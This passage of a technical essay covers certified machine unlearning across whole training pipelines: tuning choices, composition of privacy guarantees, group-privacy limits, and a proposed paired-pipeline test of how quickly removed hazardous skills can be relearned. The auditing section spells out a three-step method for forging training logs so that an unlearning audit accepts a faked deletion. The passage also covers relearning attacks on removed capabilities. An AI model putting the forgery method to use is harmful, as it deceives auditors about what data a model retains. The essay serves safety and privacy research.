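The definition covers only the choices in c and treats everything else as given. The choice of how to tune the unlearning method is easy to miss. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) notes that certified methods often have several interacting settings, and that the best combination depends on the dataset and usually takes a dedicated search to find. If the developer scores that search on the forget set, the forget set influences the model again while it is being removed.

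P also has to specify the order of the training stages, because the result of unlearning depended on that order in experiments by Yu and colleagues. Otherwise, "retrained on the remaining data" could refer to several different models.

The guarantee must also state which earlier stages of development it covers. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, at ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and calls this kind of protection an "end-to-end privacy guarantee". But the model uses the same non-private tokenizer as earlier Gemma models and the same data mixture as Gemma 2. The team also based the training configuration on the results of many other runs, with seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level. The stated ε covers the training sequences in the final run, so it doesn't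 cover a person whose text influenced only the tokenizer or the mixture. A developer who inherits such choices can't remake them without the original data, but can at least state that the guarantee takes them as given.

Human judgement is harder to handle. An engineer who stopped a run because its loss curve looked bad can't make that decision again as someone who never saw the deleted data. The developer can replace such decisions with written rules, or record each decision with the evidence behind it and treat the decision as fixed. If that evidence included the forget set, the guarantee doesn't cover the forget set's influence through that decision. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept a partial record of this kind by writing a prediction in a dated notebook before each run. They describe the notebook as self-attested, so readers have to trust the dates.

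The definition above assumes an observer who sees only the new choices and weights. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, survey definitions that make other assumptions. One of the strictest requires everything that other people ever saw to look as if the deleted person had never taken part. A service that publishes exact totals can't meet this standard, because totals published before the deletion included that person. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that protection against the most knowledgeable attacker can be excessive, and uses a weaker definition based on the system's state after a deletion. For a whole pipeline, that state would include score tables and rejected candidate models in the developer's archive.

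### Three ways to cover a choice

The developer can base the choice on data that nobody will ever delete, such as text written for the purpose. The choice then has the same distribution with or without the forget set, so it adds nothing to ε. But the developer has to predict correctly which data will never be deleted, and a paper that looks harmless today may count as hazardous after a later discovery in its field.

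A second option is to make the choice with differentially private selection. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* suggests a related approach, in which the developer creates a protected version of the dataset and trains on it first. After a deletion request, the developer can return to the model trained on the protected data and fine-tune it on the retained data. This relies on immunity to post-processing, which Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, list among the basic properties of differential privacy. Further calculations on a private output can't weaken its guarantee unless they use the private data again. A developer could therefore compare thousands of settings on the protected data without weakening the guarantee, but any settings it compares on the original records need their own protection.

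The developer can instead remake the choice after each deletion. This is exact, and for some choices, such as the data mixture, it takes little computation. If the forget set was only in the validation data, the developer may not need to run anything. Removing one validation record changes the gap between two candidates by at most one correct answer, so a candidate that leads by 20,000 correct answers is still ahead after 10,000 deletions.

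A pipeline can mix the three, for example with a tokenizer built on permanent data, a privately chosen learning rate and a data mixture that the developer remakes.

### Adding up selection and unlearning

Suppose the developer chooses c privately, trains the weights at that setting, and later unlearns the forget set with a certified method while keeping c. The total guarantee follows from two assumptions:

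- The selection procedure S satisfies the (ε₁, δ₁) inequality when one compares S(D) with S(D∖F), for the forget set as a whole.
- For every fixed c, the unlearned weights satisfy the (ε₂, δ₂) inequality when one compares them with weights trained at c on D∖F.

If both δ's are zero, the deleted data can multiply the probability of any choice by at most e^ε₁, and the probability of any weights given that choice by at most e^ε₂. The probability of getting both that choice and those weights is the product of these two probabilities, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂).

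With nonzero δ's, take any set W of pairs. Let q(c) be the probability that retraining at c gives weights for which the pair is in W. By the second assumption, the corresponding probability after unlearning is at most

min(1, e^ε₂ · q(c)) + δ₂.

The developer's actual c comes from S(D), so the next step is to average this over S(D). The δ₂ is a constant and stays as it is. The other term is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on c. By the first assumption, its average over S(D) is at most e^ε₁ times its average over S(D∖F), plus δ₁. Therefore

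Pr[U(F, P(D), T(D)) ∈ W] ≤ e^(ε₁+ε₂) · Pr[P(D∖F) ∈ W] + δ₁ + δ₂.

The same steps work with the two sides exchanged, so the whole pipeline has a guarantee of (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). For example, selection at (0.5, 10⁻⁶) and unlearning at (1, 10⁻⁶) give (1.5, 2 × 10⁻⁶), which allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of about 4.5, plus the small δ term. No published paper appears to state this result for unlearning, but the argument is the standard composition proof from differential privacy, with an unlearning step in place of the second private step.

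The second assumption has to hold for every setting the search could select, including those with little regularization, where certified methods need more noise. The developer also has to train the final model in a new run. The search picked its best run partly for how the weights performed on D, so those weights can reveal more about D than the setting does. Papernot and Steinke analyse a procedure that can release the winning model along with its setting, but every run in that procedure is private and the guarantee already covers the weights.

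*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* gives a method for the second step in deep networks. The method fine-tunes the model on the retained data with added noise, and its proof doesn't require a smooth loss function. Adding noise usually reduces accuracy. In a test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on a linear model, an older certified method scored 94.8%, compared with 96.2% for exact deletion.

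If the developer tuned without privacy, ε₁ may have no finite value, and lowering ε₂ then achieves nothing.

### Why the sum fails for a large forget set

The first assumption concerns the whole forget set, while differential privacy usually protects one record. The developer can extend that protection to a forget set of m records by considering their removal one at a time. With δ = 0, each removal changes the probability of any choice by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all m records changes it by a factor of at most e^(mε).

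| Records in the forget set | Total ε at 0.2 per record | Largest change in any probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 2 | 7.4 times |
| 100 | 20 | 485 million times |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | a factor with 869 digits |

For privacy requests, the developer can treat this as a budget. Suppose selection adds 0.05 to ε per record, unlearning adds 0.5 in total, and the developer has promised a total ε of 1. The original choice can then stay in place for ten deletions. The count includes all requests, even those from different people over several years, because the developer made the choice when all ten records were in the data. At the eleventh deletion, the developer has to choose again.

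A nonzero δ grows even faster. Removing m records one at a time multiplies it by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((m−1)ε). VaultGemma's guarantee has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence. By this formula, δ is 0.46 for 12 sequences and more than 1 for 13, so the bound guarantees nothing for 13 or more. Thirteen sequences hold about 13,000 tokens, roughly one long research paper. The training mixture could also repeat a document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee. A more precise analysis of the Gaussian noise would give better figures for small groups, but it wouldn't give a useful guarantee for a group of 10,000.

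A weak bound doesn't prove that the model learned the material, but this model does learn what many sequences have in common. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, a blog post about the same model, that it has essentially not learned a fact found in only one sequence but can generally provide a fact found in many. This is useful in a private model because it can learn general knowledge without memorizing individuals. But knowledge of how to engineer a virus, repeated across thousands of papers, is also general knowledge in this sense.

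The difficulty arises when a developer keeps a differentially private choice after a deletion without looking at the deleted records. This amounts to an unlearning method that ignores those records, and Suriyakumar and Wilson note that such a method can't improve on the limits of differential privacy.

### What remains for a hazardous corpus

A developer could try to make each record's ε small enough to cover the whole corpus. A total ε of 1 over 10,000 documents allows 0.0001 per document. Scoring candidates at that level is possible with enough validation data. The typical noise in a score averaged over ten million examples is only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 100 points for an average over 10,000 examples. But if the corpus is in the training data, the developer also has to train every candidate at that level. At ε = 2 per sequence, which is 20,000 times larger than 0.0001,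 the VaultGemma model already scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Google's non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size.

Even if this worked, it would defeat the purpose of tuning on the corpus. A small total ε means the developer would make each choice with almost the same probability if the hazardous documents were absent. Those documents can therefore hardly improve any choice, so the developer might as well leave them out.

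Before building a model, the developer can keep the hazardous documents out of the tokenizer's sample, the mixture experiments, the validation sets and the final training data. The filter that finds those documents is the exception, since someone has to build it from examples of what to remove. The guarantee would have to state that it takes the filter as given.

After the model is built, the developer can remake every choice the corpus influenced, starting with the earliest, and retrain. If the tokenizer is among those choices, this means starting over. Exact methods that need less computation may appear, since *High-Dimensional Statistics* describes the fundamental limits of unlearning as largely unknown. For now, a developer who can't start over has to give up the claim that no influence remains and instead measure what the model can do and how quickly it relearns.

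### Why proof needs records of the process

A developer who has met the definition still has to convince other people. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that neither the final weights nor an ordinary training log can do this. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. A dishonest developer can therefore keep the old model and rewrite its log:

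1. Find every step whose batch contained the deleted record.
2. Draw many random batches from the other records and compute the update that each would have produced.
3. Write the closest match into the log in place of the real batch.

In a test on a small network for handwritten digits, with 1,000 images per batch, the forged step typically produced weights within about 10⁻⁶ of the real ones. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the replacements were drawn from only a sixtieth of the images. An auditor who repeats each step and allows for small numerical differences between computers might accept a log of these forged steps.

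Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of the algorithm, because training with or without the record could have produced the same weights. The end-to-end definition already has this form, since it compares the outputs of two procedures. Forging therefore doesn't invalidate the definition, but an auditor has to check which procedure the developer ran.

Newer tools make the attack harder. Thudi and colleagues assume that the auditor must tolerate some error and that the developer may put the data in any order. Several teams have since replayed fine-tuning runs exactly, so an auditor could insist on zero error for such runs. If a published random seed also fixes the order of the records, the developer can't pick convenient replacements. Neither measure stops someone from adding a copy of the deleted record under another name. Thudi and colleagues suggest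 combining verifiable computing, which proves what data a calculation used, with controls on where the data came from.

Pipeline choices are even easier to forge than training steps. A developer can claim that a learning rate of 0.003 would have been chosen without the deleted data, and countless datasets are consistent with that claim. For an auditor to check it, the developer has to commit to a log of the selection process before any deletion request arrives, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the log. The log should include the list of candidates, the rule for choosing among them, the random seeds, the data behind each score, and each candidate's result on every validation record. An auditor could then drop the deleted records from the scores and apply the rule again. If the forget set was in the training data, the auditor would also have to retrain the candidates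 without it.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* proves that the deletion itself also requires stored information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that, for ridge regression with d features, a developer must store on the order of d² numbers to handle any single deletion exactly, or about a million for their 1,024 features.

These records also create a privacy risk. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) warns that stored side information can expose an unlearning system to privacy breaches. A table of validation results shows who was in the validation set, so the developer has to delete a person's entries along with their data. The published fingerprint can stay if the developer designs it so that nobody can test a guessed record against it.

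### A challenge to retraining as the standard

Cohen and colleagues object to perfect retraining because it can expose people who never asked for deletion. For example, the median of 1, 4 and 9 is 4. If the owner of the 9 leaves, and the rule for an even number of records is to take the lower of the two middle values, the median changes to 1, which reveals someone else's number.

Publishing a median exposes a record even without deletions, so the leak could be blamed on the median. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that a developer can perform with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. In one version, the developer counts the copies of each number in the dataset and publishes approximately how many of those counts leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Each number from 1 to n may belong to one honest person, and the attacker owns many copies of every number,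 always a multiple of three. To find out how many honest people hold a number in some group, the attacker deletes two copies of each number in that group. The attacker's remaining copies of each then leave remainder 1, so the full count leaves remainder 2 only if an honest person also holds that number. The published figure is therefore approximately the answer the attacker wants. Deleting a third copy of each number makes the attacker's copies a multiple of three again, so the attacker can repeat the process with another group. With enough repetitions, the attacker can reconstruct almost the entire honest dataset.

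This version requires the attacker to own a great many records. In a refined version, the attacker needs far fewer records than the attack exposes, but the initial release has a weaker δ than usual. Both tasks are artificial, and the result doesn't show that ordinary models leak this way.

Reselection can cause a similar leak in the example of the 200 answers (this extension is not from the paper). Suppose 115 people say yes and 85 say no, and the developer publishes only whether the mean or zero won. An attacker who controls 15 of the yeses deletes them one at a time, and the developer chooses again after each deletion. The winner changes from the mean to zero at the 11th deletion. It would have changed at the 9th with 114 yeses and at the 13th with 116, so the attacker learns the exact number of yeses. An attacker who knew all the answers but one could then work out the remaining one. If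 the developer had kept the first choice, the attacker would have learned only that the mean won at the start.

Cohen and colleagues propose requiring that anyone who has the first release and the deleted records be able to simulate all the later releases. This protects people whose records aren't deleted, but it doesn't require forgetting. For example, a developer who publishes an exact median once and then ignores every deletion request meets the requirement. The requirement therefore can't replace comparison with retraining, though it would be a sensible second condition in an end-to-end guarantee.

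Some systems can meet both conditions. Suppose a developer adds random noise of 3 to a total of 100 and publishes 103. When someone whose value is 9 leaves, the developer publishes 94. This has the same distribution as a fresh noisy total of the remaining values and reveals nothing new about those values. Cohen and colleagues generalize this into a method in which the developer finds the sums that a calculation depends on, adds noise to them once, and afterwards only subtracts what people delete.

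Bhattacharjee and colleagues' ridge regression looks suitable for this recipe, because its weights and the squared error at each penalty strength depend on the data only through sums. If the developer added suitable noise to those sums at the start, every later model and new choice of penalty would depend only on the noisy sums and the deleted records. Nobody appears to have tried this with their pipeline. The noise would lower accuracy, and the developer would have to drop self-training, which needs the individual images.

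### A paired-pipeline test

For large models, a safety team can at least measure whether inherited choices make a removed skill easier to restore. The following design is a proposal, and no one appears to have run it:

1. Set aside the hazardous documents and any test questions based on them.
2. Search for the best pipeline choices twice, once with the hazardous material available for training and scoring candidates and once without it. Use the same list of options, the same rules and the same amount of computation.
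3. Train new models from random weights with each set of choices, drawing only on the remaining data.
4. Test all the models for the hazardous skill. Then fine-tune them on hazardous text, and record how many tokens each needs to reach a fixed score.

Both groups of final models are trained without the hazardous data, so any systematic difference between them must come from the choices. The team should compare the choices before training the final models. If the two searches produce the same choices, the final models have the same distribution and step 3 is unnecessary.

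The team has to repeat the whole search several times in each group. Training ten models from one pair of searches would show how much the random seed matters, but not how much the choices vary from search to search. Suppose repeating the search typically changes the amount of training needed to relearn the removed data by a factor of 1.4 (an invented figure). The comparison would then have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.7 with five searches per group, or about 1.25 with 20. This is affordable for models with 100 million parameters but not for frontier models, so the team would have to test a few larger models and look for a trend.

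A third group, whose search uses harmless biology papers in place of the hazardous ones, would help explain any difference. If its models relearn as quickly as those tuned on hazardous papers, the cause is probably a general preference for biology, and removing the hazardous papers from the search wouldn't help. The team could also transfer one choice at a time between groups, for example by training with the mixture from one search and the learning rate from the other.

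The relearning attack must be strong enough to reveal a difference. The team should try several learning rates on every model and count the fastest recovery, as a real attacker would. It should also keep some hazardous questions out of both the search and the fine-tuning, so that the first group can't benefit from having tuned on the same questions. The team could also borrow a method that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use for hidden layers, which is to retrain several models without the deleted data and treat the range of their scores as the target. A model that scores above the range still holds something from the deleted data, and one that scores far below it has lost more than retraining would remove, which an observer could also notice.

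The team should decide before the test how large a difference would matter. Suppose it will accept choices that reduce the training needed to relearn the hazardous data by up to 20%. If the confidence interval runs from a 30% reduction to a 10% increase, the difference isn't significant, but the team still can't rule out a reduction larger than 20% and so hasn't shown that the choices are safe to keep. It would need to run more searches or use the choices made without the hazardous data.
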